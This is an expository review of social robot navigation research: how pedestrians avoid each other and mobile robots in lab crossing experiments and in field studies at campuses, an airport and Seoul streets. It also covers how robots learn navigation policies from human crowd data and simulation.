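# How people behave around mobile robots, and what this means for robots that learn from human crowds

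## How people share walking space, and how robots learn from it

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that studies how robots move among people, such as floor cleaners in airports or delivery robots on pavements. These robots have to do more than avoid collisions, because people on foot also follow unspoken rules about who goes first, how much room to leave and who adjusts. When two people cross an airport hall on paths that meet, one typically slows a little, the other turns slightly away, and both walk on. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a clumsier meeting, filmed in a large European airport. A couple, and a mother with her child, were crossing a hall when a cleaning robot stopped directly in their path. Both groups stopped too, and for a few seconds nobody moved. Then the walkers set off around the robot, one group on each side, and the robot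 started up again, straight into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along to get past in time.

The encounter went well by a measure that counts only collisions, but the walkers could not tell whether the robot was yielding (slowing, stopping or turning so that the other party passes first) or had simply stopped. Brown and colleagues chose their clips to show what is distinctive about robot movement, so the scene does not show how often this happens.

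Many robots now learn to move from records of people walking among other people, or from simulated crowds that imitate them. To judge whether the rules learned this way still hold when one party is a robot, we first need to know the rules people follow with each other, which experimenters have measured in some detail.

### Two walkers on crossing paths

The standard experiment puts two people on courses that would bring them together and measures what each does about it. Its central quantity is the minimal predicted distance (MPD): how close the two will come if neither changes speed or direction. Let **r** be the position of one walker relative to the other, and **v** their relative velocity. For two people who are still approaching each other,

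$$\text{MPD}=\frac{|r_x v_y-r_y v_x|}{\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}}$$

If two people walk at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles, and one is half a metre nearer the crossing point, the formula gives a distance of about 0.35 metres between the centres of their bodies at their closest. They will bump into each other unless at least one of them changes speed or direction.

Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018), in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, add a sign to this distance for encounters between a person and a robot. The signed minimal predicted distance is positive if the person would pass the crossing point first and negative if the robot would, so a change of sign partway through an encounter shows that the crossing order has flipped.

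Anne-Hélène Olivier's group in Rennes introduced the unsigned measure in *Minimal predicted distance*, an experiment with 30 walkers. People changed their movement only when the predicted distance was below about a metre. When they reacted, the predicted distance first held steady while the two observed each other, then rose, then levelled off before they met because they had already adjusted enough to avoid a collision.

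In *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, Olivier, Marin and colleagues (2013) had 30 people walk in pairs between the corners of a 15-metre square. Timed start signals put them on a collision course, and walls hid them from each other until both had reached their normal pace. In 260 trials, the walkers were on course to pass less than a metre apart when they first saw each other. They increased this predicted distance from 0.38 to 0.86 metres on average during the main part of the adjustment, which took about 1.4 seconds and ended 1.6 seconds before they passed.

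To measure each walker's contribution, the researchers calculated how much each change of speed or heading altered the predicted distance at that instant, then added up the effects. Even a slight early turn is therefore counted by how much it changed that distance. The walker who passed second contributed 56.8% of the total, and the one who passed first contributed 43.2%. In the first half of the manoeuvre, the second walker's changes of speed, mostly slowing down, accounted for over 35% of the effect. Each walker's turning accounted for about a quarter, and the first walker's changes of speed for only 15%.

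Whoever was slightly ahead at first sight almost always stayed ahead, although walkers who crossed first and those who crossed second were going at practically the same speed. Vassallo and colleagues explain this as a way of saving effort. Using the averages above, increasing a lead from 0.38 to 0.86 metres takes a change of 0.48 metres, while swapping places and passing 0.86 metres behind would take a change of 1.24 metres.

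These are averages from young adults crossing at right angles in an empty laboratory, with no luggage and no hurry, and both people in each pair cooperated. *Adjustments of Speed and Path when Avoiding Collisions with Another Pedestrian* (Huber, Su and colleagues, 2014) tested pairs in which only one person did. Ten participants walked 12 metres while a confederate matched their speed so as to meet them halfway, and held his course whatever they did. Participants passed in front of him in three of the 450 trials with a crossing path, and behind him in the rest. When he crossed at 45 or 90 degrees, they changed both path and speed, but at 135 degrees they changed only their path. So people can manage with a partner who does nothing to avoid a collision. However, the participants knew beforehand that he would not react, and people in a public place such as an airport are not told this about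 the people they meet.

Studies of two walkers also don't show how people move in a crowd. *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers* (Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to one person meeting two others. The two may leave a gap wide enough to walk through, which can open or close as all three move.

### Hesitation, height and custom

When two people walk toward each other, they sometimes both step to the same side, which is known as mutual hesitation. *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 45 pairs of people. Each pair walked toward each other along a taped line and could step aside only in a short zone in the middle. Mutual hesitation occurred in 9.2% of trials when the zone was 20 centimetres long and in 8.3% when it was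 80. The experimenters had dropped longer zones after a pilot study because people avoided each other too easily in them, so the rate on an ordinary pavement is probably lower.

Head direction was the best predictor of hesitation. In the last few tenths of a second before anyone stepped aside, pairs who passed smoothly had already turned their heads apart, while pairs who hesitated still held their heads more nearly in line. People seem to judge which side the other person intends to take largely from the head, and a floor-cleaning machine has no head to give that cue.

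Whether people step aside also depends somewhat on who they meet. *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* includes observations of 1,018 pedestrians in a busy shopping street who met confederates of different heights. The statistical model predicted that 54% would step aside for the shortest man, at 170 centimetres, and 84% for the tallest, at 200. But height explained only 7% of the variation for men and under 5% for women.

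People often avoid walking through the empty space between two people who are talking. Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible walls*, ran four field experiments with 4,911 people to see whether walkers go through a conversation or around it. In one, two women stood facing each other about five feet apart across the entrance to an outdoor hallway. Only 6 of 51 people walked between them, whereas all 22 people walked between two chairs placed in the same position. But in a separate experiment on a busy path, pedestrians were more likely to cut through a conversation if others had just done so. A robot that detects only obstacles and free floor would treat the gap between the women the same as the gap between the chairs.

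Walking customs also differ by country. According to Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, people in the United States, Spain and Germany prefer the right side of a walkway, while people in Singapore, Japan and India prefer the left.

### Three ways to teach a robot

Writing all of this down as instructions is hard, which is one reason roboticists turned to learning. The robot learns a policy, a rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. The policy is often a trained neural network. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy receives a map of walkable ground, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people nearby and the location of the goal. Ten times a second, it produces a forward speed and a turning rate.

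Robots can learn from the recorded paths of pedestrians. Cameras above a square or corridor track everyone who passes, and a network learns to predict where each person will go next. The robot can then plan around those predictions, or treat itself as another pedestrian and take the path the network predicts for a person in its place. Marpally and colleagues recorded 43.5 hours of this kind of overhead tracking data for ACME, a dataset from eight sites in five countries. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so although the dataset is unusually varied, it leaves out most of the places where people walk.

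Robots can also learn from a person who drives them through real crowds. The robot records its sensor readings and the driver's actions, and a network learns to reproduce the driver's choices, which is called imitation learning. ACME holds 29.35 hours of these recordings from seven types of robot. With this method, the people nearby are meeting a machine, or something like one. Three of the eight teams used a suitcase-shaped robot that a human operator guides by hand, so a passer-by may well see a traveller with luggage.

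In the third method, reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error, nearly always in simulation because early errors would hurt people. The designers write a reward, which is a score for each outcome, and the policy gradually changes toward whatever scores higher. Wang and colleagues give 5 points for reaching the goal, take away 5 for a collision, and add or subtract small amounts along the way for progress, delay, driving backward and jerky turning. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) objects that hand-written rewards reduce social behaviour to fixed criteria. The objection is fair, because nothing in Wang and colleagues' reward would stop a robot from driving between people who are talking to each other.

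Some researchers combine these methods. Wang and colleagues took 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos from the internet, recovered the paths of the people in them, and let a simulated robot practise among those people by trial and error. The people are non-reactive pedestrians, who move as if the robot were absent, because the recording fixes their paths. Reactive pedestrians take account of the robot as they move. The robot's policy did better after training on the replayed people than after training on either of the two reactive models that the researchers tried, even though reactive pedestrians ought to make for better practice. One possible reason is that a model leaves out the odd things real people do.

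### Where simulated pedestrians get their manners

A simulated crowd needs a rule of its own, and two are very common. The first is the social force model, which computes a walker's movement as the sum of a pull toward the goal and pushes from people and obstacles. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, wrote it as an equation for the change in a walker's preferred velocity **w**:

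$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt}=\frac{v^{0}\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{v}}{\tau}+\sum\mathbf{f}_{\text{people}}+\sum\mathbf{f}_{\text{walls}}+\sum\mathbf{f}_{\text{attractions}}+\text{random variation}$$

The first term, the pull, draws the actual velocity **v** back toward the desired speed *v*⁰ in the direction **e** of the goal. The time τ, half a second in the simulations, sets how quickly this happens. Attractions include friends and shop windows. The push from another person fades quickly with distance and is halved if that person is outside the walker's field of view. For example, a simulated walker heading for a door drifts left when somebody comes close on the right, then swings back once that person has passed.

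With little more than this, simulated crowds form lanes, as real ones do. The model fits single encounters less well. Under the model, people should mainly change path, but Huber and colleagues found that walkers also changed speed when their paths crossed at 45 and 90 degrees, and judged these results incompatible with the existing models.

The other rule is ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), in which simulated walkers share the task of avoiding a collision. For each pair, it finds the relative velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time, calculates the smallest change that would prevent it, and in its standard form assigns half of that change to each walker. If two walkers must alter their relative velocity by 0.4 metres per second to miss each other, each alters their own by 0.2. Real walkers share the avoidance unevenly, depending on who passes first. A more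 serious limitation is that ORCA relies on both walkers making their share of the change. If one makes half the change and the other makes none, they are still on a collision course, at least until the next recalculation.

ORCA is still in common use. In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a robot among simulated pedestrians that steer using ORCA. The robot first imitates demonstrations from an ORCA controller, an already trained policy and human drivers, in a 6:3:1 ratio, and then trains with reinforcement learning. So the robot starts mostly by imitating ORCA's rule of shared avoidance, among simulated pedestrians that follow the same rule.

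### Freezing, and the shift from training to use

A robot that ignores how people share space can also get stuck. A cautious planner predicts where each person might go, adds a margin for uncertainty and looks for a path through the remaining space. In a dense crowd, every path appears blocked, so the robot stops. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. Marpally and colleagues give the example of a robot trained to keep a fixed minimum distance from everyone, which behaves well in an empty corridor but would probably freeze in a packed one.

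Trautman argues that better prediction of each person would not stop the robot from freezing, because the error is in predicting people as if they ignored the robot. Pedestrians get through dense crowds by making room for one another, so the gap that a walker uses often does not exist until the walker approaches. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore build the assumption that people will cooperate into the planner. This keeps the robot moving only if people do make room for it.

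Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. For example, a robot might learn in Singapore, where people keep left, and then work in Michigan, where they keep right. Imitation learning can also cause a shift by itself. A small error takes the robot slightly off any path that a demonstrator took, where it has no example to follow, so its next error is larger. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy purely to imitate the people who had filmed their videos, it reached the goal in 55.3% of simulated test episodes. Training by trial and error on the same videos raised that to 91.4%, partly because the robot had practised recovering from its own mistakes.

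That kind of practice cannot correct a shift that occurs just because the robot is a robot. The walkers in the recordings were reacting to a person. If people react differently to a machine, the robot will meet behaviour that was never in its data, and only experiments that replace one walker with a robot can show whether they do. Helbing and Molnár thought a simple equation could describe pedestrians because people are used to the situations they normally meet and react to them almost automatically. For new situations, they recommended a model in which people weigh their options and decide. Meeting a robot is still new for many people, so the simple equation may not describe how they react to it.

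## Who gives way when a person and a robot cross paths

To test whether people treat a robot like another walker, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, repeated a crossing experiment in a gymnasium with a wheeled robot in place of one of the two people. They tracked the signed minimal predicted distance throughout each encounter, which showed who was on course to pass first at the start and who actually did.

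For paths that cross at right angles, the signed distance is

$$\text{SMPD}=\frac{v_p\,d_r-v_r\,d_p}{\sqrt{v_p^2+v_r^2}}$$

where the person is $d_p$ metres from the crossing point and walks at speed $v_p$, and the robot is $d_r$ metres from it and moves at speed $v_r$. Suppose both move at 1.4 metres per second, and the person has 4.0 metres to go while the robot has 4.4. The formula gives +0.28 metres. The person is on course to pass first, but so narrowly that the two would collide.

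If the robot holds its speed and direction, the person can avoid it by speeding up to pass in front or slowing down to pass behind. Speeding up to 1.55 metres per second raises the signed distance to +0.58 metres. Passing behind with the same clearance means slowing to about 1.04 metres per second, which takes the signed distance through zero to −0.58 metres. Slowing down therefore requires more than twice the change in speed. A real walker would probably turn a little as well, but the calculation shows why someone with a small lead normally keeps it.

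### A robot that held its course

Seven volunteers, six of them men, each walked across the gymnasium 40 times. Walls two metres high hid the robot until each volunteer came through a gap in the middle. The robot was 1.42 metres tall, weighed 25 kilograms and had a base less than half a metre wide. The control system measured each walker's speed on the way to the gap and timed the robot to reach the crossing point up to 0.6 seconds before or after the person. The robot then drove straight ahead at 1.4 metres per second, about normal walking pace, whatever the person did. The researchers had told the participants that a moving obstacle might get in their way.

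Vassallo and colleagues analysed 243 trials, excluding those in which the robot stood still on purpose and nine in which it failed to start. In 70 of the 243 (29%), a person who was on course to pass first let the robot go first instead. The robot passed first in all 69 trials in which it was ahead at the start.

The 29% underestimates how readily people gave way, because it includes trials in which the person had no lead to give up. People started ahead in 174 trials and gave up the lead in 70 of them, or 40%.

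Even that figure includes many trials in which the person was far enough ahead to ignore the robot. Vassallo and colleagues sorted the 104 trials in which the person stayed ahead into fifths by starting lead, and the median in the lowest fifth was 0.73 metres. People therefore kept a lead smaller than that in only about ten trials. In the 70 trials in which the person gave up the lead, the median starting lead was 0.29 metres, and the researchers later gave the range as 0 to 0.6 metres. So when the lead was small enough to threaten a collision, people let the robot go first in roughly 70 of 80 trials.

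These reversals required a larger adjustment, changing the signed distance by a median of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.46 metres when people started behind the robot and stayed there. In other respects, people avoided the robot much as they avoid each other. They made almost no adjustment when the predicted distance was already above a metre, and they finished avoiding the robot well before it passed.

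Vassallo and colleagues think passing in front of the robot felt dangerous, and they suggest three reasons. People did not know what was controlling the robot or where it was going. They had little experience of robots, whereas they meet other walkers every day and can expect some cooperation from them. The robot also looked heavy and metallic, and a collision could have hurt their legs. A simpler possibility is that participants learned during the experiment that the robot never gave way. Each of them met it dozens of times, so even someone who began with no opinion about robots had plenty of chances to notice.

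### A robot that made room

In their second experiment, Vassallo and colleagues programmed the same model of robot to help avoid collisions. The control system detected who was ahead when the person came through the gap. Two metres before the crossing point, the robot changed course to pass behind the person if the person was ahead, and in front otherwise. Ten volunteers, eight of them men, walked 30 trials each, which gave 279 usable trials with a moving robot.

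| Start and outcome | Robot on a fixed course (2017) | Robot that adapted (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead, person passed first | 104 | 144 |
| Person ahead, robot passed first | 70 | 22 |
| Robot ahead, robot passed first | 69 | 110 |
| Robot ahead, person passed first | 0 | 3 |
| All trials | 243 | 279 |
| Share of the person's leads given up | 70 of 174 (40%) | 22 of 166 (13%) |

People now gave up a lead in 22 trials, which is 8% of all trials and 13% of the 166 in which they had a lead. Those who started between 0.39 and 0.74 metres ahead passed first in 94% of trials. According to the researchers, people in the first experiment had consistently given way when they were less than about 0.8 metres ahead.

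Vassallo and colleagues conclude that people treat a robot much like another walker if it follows human avoidance rules. If so, how a robot moves matters more than the fact that it is a robot. This would help designers, who can change how a robot moves, but the two experiments support the conclusion only moderately.

One weakness is the small number of participants. Trials by the same person are not independent, and each participant contributed about 36 analysed trials, so three very cautious people could have accounted for nearly all of the 70 reversals in 2017. The paper does not break the reversals down by person. The second paper reports that nine of the ten participants gave up a lead at least once, so the reversals that remained did not all come from one person.

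The instructions also differed. Participants in the first experiment expected a moving obstacle, while those in the second knew that a robot might adapt its path to theirs. Someone who has just been told that the robot may give way has a good reason to keep going, regardless of what it then does.

The adaptive robot drove in a straight line, just like the earlier one, until it was two metres from the crossing point. A walker who had already decided to press on by then had seen no sign in that trial that the robot would make room, and must have relied on the instructions or on earlier trials. If people were learning from earlier trials, the 22 reversals should cluster near the start of each session. The paper doesn't break them down by trial number, so we can't tell whether they do.

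Finally, the signed distance depends on the movements of both the person and the robot. When the adaptive robot steered behind a person, its turn increased the person's lead and made a reversal less likely, even if the person felt as wary as before. The robot's steering probably also explains the wide clearances, which had a median of 1.08 metres when the person went first and 1.14 metres when the robot did. In an earlier experiment that Vassallo and colleagues cite for comparison, two people crossing in similar conditions passed 0.81 metres apart.

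### Separating the motion from the machine

Neither experiment tested how people cross paths with another person under the same conditions. For that comparison, Vassallo and colleagues relied on earlier studies of pairs of people, in which whoever was ahead nearly always stayed ahead. But in those pairs, both people were adapting. To know whether people treated the 2017 robot differently from a person, we would need to see how they respond to a human walker who adapts as little as the robot did.

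Huber and colleagues came close to testing this with their unyielding confederate, but he aimed to arrive at the same moment as the participants, so neither side had a lead to reverse. Their paper therefore has no human figure comparable to the 40%. Participants almost always went behind him, which looks like even more deference than the robot received. Huber and colleagues mention who passed first only to explain why they left the three exceptions out of an analysis. The study does show that people will let a stubborn human go first when both would arrive at the same time, at least if they know in advance that he won't react.

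Evidence from virtual reality suggests otherwise. In *Influence of path curvature on collision avoidance behaviour between two walkers*, 22 people avoided a virtual human who followed a set path, either straight or curved. The crossing order rarely reversed, although it did so more often with a tight curve than with a straight path when the virtual human approached from in front. So people don't automatically give way to a walker who doesn't adjust to them, and the 2017 robot's failure to adjust may not fully explain why people gave way to it. However, a virtual human can't injure anyone, so we should expect the same result if people gave way to the robot because they feared injury.

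A clean test would keep the motion the same and change only what moves. *Collision avoidance behavior between walkers* took this approach with sixteen people, who used a joystick to steer through a virtual room while something crossed their path at a right angle without reacting to them. It appeared as a cylinder, a sphere, a pair of legs, a trunk or a complete walker. An equivalent test in a gymnasium would have a robot and a person take turns on the same path, under the same instructions. Some participants would meet a version that adapts, and others a version that does not.

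Corridor experiments usually don't test a person in the robot's place for comparison. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor (2018)* tested 11 people walking down a corridor with no robot, with a slow robot and with a fast one. This shows the effect of adding a robot, but adding a person might have had the same effect.

*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions (2026)* instead keeps the robot the same and changes who controls it. Software steered the robot in some trials, and in others an operator at the end of the hall drove it by remote control without the pedestrians' knowledge. In pilot tests the operators often slowed the robot down, so the researchers fixed its speed at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second to keep the trials comparable. The operators could still steer as a person would, but they could no longer slow down, which is a large part of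 how one walker lets another pass first.

The evidence so far suggests that people give way less to a robot that makes room for them, provided they have some reason to expect that it will. We don't yet know whether they would treat a person who moved the same way any differently.

### Speed, distance and what people expect to meet

Researchers mostly measure distance and comfort when a person and a robot meet head-on in a corridor, because there is no crossing order to record. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk toward a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. Each volunteer met the robot five times at the same robot speed, either 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 4.04 with the slower robot and 3.56 with the faster one. Comfort rose steeply as the closest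 distance between person and robot increased to about half a metre, then levelled off.

Their data only weakly test the suggestion that people are wary because robots are new to them. Average ratings showed no clear trend over the five encounters at either speed, but 20 of the 32 volunteers were already familiar with mobile robots, and five short meetings may be too few to change anyone's mind. A person can also feel comfortable because they have stepped well out of the way.

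The robot in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* could not change its path, so only the person could make extra room. Participants clearly moved aside when it passed at the smallest distance, and they were more comfortable when it came toward them than in overtaking encounters. The paper raises the possibility that people get annoyed with a robot that leaves all the avoiding to them. Still, people can manage such a robot. Participants in *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* got past an oncoming one in every trial, with an average closest distance of 0.66 metres.

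These numbers are hard to combine because researchers prepare people for the robot in such different ways. Ten participants in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot (2026)* were told to react to it as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk. The six graduate students in *A Study in Zucker (2023)* were told to walk as they normally would in the lobby where the experiment took place. People who imagine a bicycle will probably expect something fast that can't stop at once, and leave more room for it. The experimental setting also affects what people expect. Vassallo and colleagues point out that participants expect the robot to behave safely, and that people outside an experiment would probably act differently.

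### Robots that show which side they will take

A robot that yields may still confuse people if they can't tell it is yielding. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, designed cues for a robot to use at a doorway that only one party can go through at a time. They tested the cues online, so they measured how people judged the cues, not whether they would walk through the door.

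Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) ran two studies with 45 people each for *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway to put stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot travelled in the opposite direction. The robot signalled which side it would pass on only by veering toward that side early. Roboticists call motion legible if an onlooker can quickly tell from it what the robot is going to do.

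To produce this motion, the controller compares 250 possible paths over the next three seconds, and repeats the comparison 20 times a second. It scores each path for progress and safety, then adds a bonus if the path would make the robot's intended side easy to guess. In the simplest version, the pedestrian's guess that the robot will pass on the left is

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{-C_L/\lambda}}{e^{-C_L/\lambda}+e^{-C_R/\lambda}}$$

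$C_L$ and $C_R$ measure the cost of the robot's path if it were heading left or right. A path that makes sense only if the robot is going left has a low $C_L$ and a high $C_R$. When λ is 1, the probability of left is 73% if $C_R$ exceeds $C_L$ by one unit, and 95% if it exceeds it by three. A higher λ represents a less attentive pedestrian, whose guess stays closer to 50%. Early movements receive a larger bonus than late ones because a signal helps little once the robot and the pedestrian are side by side.

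In the first study, every participant met five versions of the robot. One gave no deliberate signal, one signalled only which end of the hallway it was heading for, and one picked a side at random and signalled that. The other two adapted to the person. One chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the pair already seemed to be settling on.

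The main measure of movement was human average acceleration, a person's acceleration averaged over their whole path in a trial. A high value means abrupt changes of movement. People moved more smoothly with all three versions that signalled a side than with the version that gave no signal or the one that signalled its destination. Smoother movement does not mean that the robot yielded more, because someone who steps aside early and gently for the robot will have a lower average acceleration than someone who holds their ground until the last moment.

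In an exploratory analysis, Goyal and colleagues added two measures that show more about who did the avoiding. Conflict-resolution time is how many seconds before the person and robot are closest the minimal predicted distance rises above 0.8 metres and stays there. The robot's share of the avoidance is calculated by comparing, at each step, how much the robot's change in velocity reduced the risk of collision with how much the person's did.

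| What the robot signalled | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The side already emerging (Social Momentum) | 1.63 | 23% |
| A side picked at random | 1.22 | 18% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% |

Encounters settled about a second earlier when the robot signalled a side than when it gave no signal. Signalling its destination did not help, which is not surprising in a corridor, where people can already see which end the robot is heading for but need to know whether to go left or right.

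The last column shows that people did more than three quarters of the avoiding, even with the most accommodating version of the robot. By comparison, when two people cross paths, the one who passes first contributes about 43% of the avoiding. The comparison is rough, since one figure comes from head-on meetings in a narrow hallway and the other from right-angled crossings in an open room. The robot also could not have moved far out of anyone's way in the time available, because its top speed was 0.33 metres per second, while participants averaged 1.11.

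People also seem to have let the robot choose the side. When it signalled nothing or only its destination, the person and the robot passed on the side customary among these participants in 76% and 81% of encounters, respectively. When it signalled a side picked at random, the figure fell to 51%, about what we would expect if people went along with the robot's choice. People moved more smoothly with this random version than with the versions that left the choice to them, so the breach of custom did not seem to disturb their movements much. But they rated it as less competent than the two versions that adapted, and one participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

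The second study repeated the task with 45 new people, who were distracted by listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone while they walked. Their average speed was 0.96 metres per second, and each met three of the five versions of the robot. Encounters with Social Momentum settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that gave no signal, and people's movements were again smoother. People rated the three versions they met about the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

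## What passers-by do around robots in public places

The volunteers in the crossing experiments knew they would meet a robot, and the experimenters made sure that the two paths would cross. On a square or a pavement, people usually have room to walk past a robot, and many have no reason to pay attention to it. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) tracked pedestrians at two outdoor sites, with and without a robot present, to see how often passers-by respond to one.

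One site was a pathway between two office buildings, 50 metres long and 20 wide. The other was an open plaza on a university campus, 50 metres by 60. An overhead camera recorded people at the busiest times of the working day over two weeks, and software turned the images into 18,669 walking paths. Most of these, 15,461, were recorded when no robot was there.

For another 2,948 paths, one of three robots stood still in the area. The Toyota HSR is a wheeled robot with an arm, built to work around people. The Neobotix MPO700 is an industrial wheeled platform, and the Unitree Go1 walks on four legs. For the last 260 paths, an operator drove the Go1 along a set route by remote control.

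The researchers then labelled each path by hand as avoidance if the person left their expected path to keep a distance from the robot, attraction if they approached or turned toward it, and neutrality if they hardly changed their path or speed.

| Robot | Paths recorded | Avoidance | Attraction | Neither | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, stationary | 1,090 | 27.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
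| MPO700, stationary | 837 | 34.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, stationary | 1,021 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 260 | 26.1% | 8.0% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

About two thirds of people walked on without a visible response, whichever robot was there. How the rest responded depended partly on the type of robot. People avoided the industrial platform most often, and when both robots stood still, they were nearly five times as likely to approach the four-legged robot as the industrial one.

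### Reading the Bonn percentages

The neutral label describes only movement, so someone who stares at the robot, smiles and walks on counts as neutral. So does someone who was never going to pass near it. Walkers in the gymnasium hardly adjusted to a robot that would pass more than a metre away, and most people on a plaza 60 metres across probably have that much room. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how close each person would have come without adjusting, so their labels can't distinguish people who held their course toward the robot from people who had no need to change it.

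A person who keeps to their path but slows down to let the robot go first fits neither the avoidance nor the neutral category. The definition of avoidance mentions only a change of path, and neutrality requires that neither path nor speed changes much. This gap matters most for the moving robot, which people can let past just by slowing down.

Agrawal and colleagues give no measure of how often two labellers would agree. They also labelled responses only when a robot was present, so the labels have no baseline. Mixing in some paths recorded without a robot, without telling the labellers which were which, would have shown how often an ordinary bend in someone's path looks like avoidance. People may also walk around a stationary robot just because it is in their way. Comparing it with a litter bin of the same size in the same place would show how much of the 26 to 34% was a response to a robot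 in particular.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a moving robot repels people more strongly than a stationary one. They base this on average distance, which was 17 centimetres greater when the robot moved. The paper gives no spread for the averages, so the difference may be due to chance. The avoidance rates for the Go1 don't support the conclusion either, since they were almost the same whether it moved or stood still.

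Average distance is a doubtful measure of how strongly a robot repels people. People stayed about as far from the stationary MPO700 as from the stationary Go1, although they avoided the MPO700 noticeably more often. The average distance from a moving robot also depends on where its operator drives it.

The moving robot's percentages seem to come from fewer than 260 paths, because the unrounded attraction rate, 7.96%, does not give a whole number of people out of 260. The only total up to 260 that produces both published percentages is 226, which would mean 59 people avoided the moving robot and 18 approached it. With numbers that small, the true avoidance rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 32%. The paper also reports that the moving robot attracted the largest share of people, but its lead over the stationary Go1 amounts to less than one person.

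Another problem is that the analysis excludes some passers-by. The researchers first removed paths that did not look like ordinary walking. They dropped paths shorter than 3.5 metres and those in which the person moved faster than 2.7 metres per second, which excludes runners and cyclists. They also dropped people who lingered, circled or looped back. These filters make sense for studying people on their way somewhere, and the researchers later built a model to predict such walks.

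But the same filters would remove a child who runs up to the robot, a student who walks around it for a better look, and anyone who stands in front of it to see what it will do. The paper doesn't report how many paths each filter removed. The 2 to 8% figure covers only people who approached briefly and then carried on, so the full share who approached was probably higher. A robot that learned from these paths would have few or no examples of someone deliberately blocking its way.

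The people were also mostly students and university staff, and the software gave a new number to anyone who left the scene and came back. Someone who crossed the plaza twice a day for two weeks could appear in the data twenty times. Still, PeRoI includes a count of the people who did not react to the robot, which most field studies of robots lack.

### Robots that stop, and robots that ask people to move

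Observers who stay with a robot can see things that a path on a map does not show, such as how one person's reaction affects the next person. Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of video in three public areas of an airport, following two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high. They picked out 40 scenes, each between ten seconds and three minutes long, and transcribed 22 shorter clips movement by movement.

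Brown and colleagues use the scene with the mother and child to illustrate what they call the halting problem, in which people stop because a machine has stopped for no apparent reason. Researchers first described it in self-driving cars, some of which appear to wait for another car and then start moving just as the other car does.

People can also make room for a robot that then doesn't use the space. In another clip, a cleaning robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled slightly left and right in place, so the second person widened the gap further. The robot then turned away and went around the queue, and the third person had to get out of its way. PeRoI's filters would probably have excluded this scene, because people in a queue hardly walk.

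Whether a robot gets in people's way also depends on when it works. One robot was sweeping an empty area in front of a gate when a plane arrived and its passengers came through. The robot got stuck among them behind a luggage trolley, partly blocking their way, until the cleaning supervisor drove it off manually. The cleaners prefer to use the robots at night, when the gates are quieter.

Pedestrians in Seoul adjusted to delivery robots much more routinely. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two districts where the robots had been operating for at least 18 months. They walked alongside the robots, took notes and photographs, and interviewed shop staff, robot operators and more than 30 people who regularly shared the street with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers.

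When a robot approached, pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robot kept going. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots and that robots need not yield in return.

The robots prompted people to move aside. When someone was in the way, the robot honked like a car or played a polite female voice announcing a delivery and asking to pass. It usually went around dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots silently. One robot honked repeatedly at someone who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but silently took a detour when it met a barking dog. So the robots could go around obstacles, and their designers chose to have people move instead.

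This makes it hard to tell how much of the yielding was a response to a robot and how much to being asked. People would probably also make way for a courier with a trolley who said "excuse me", but Cheon and Shin did not observe couriers for comparison. They also do not count how many people stepped aside and how many did not. Human operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots and could change their speed or route with a controller, so a person may have made some of the decisions that appeared to be the robots' own.

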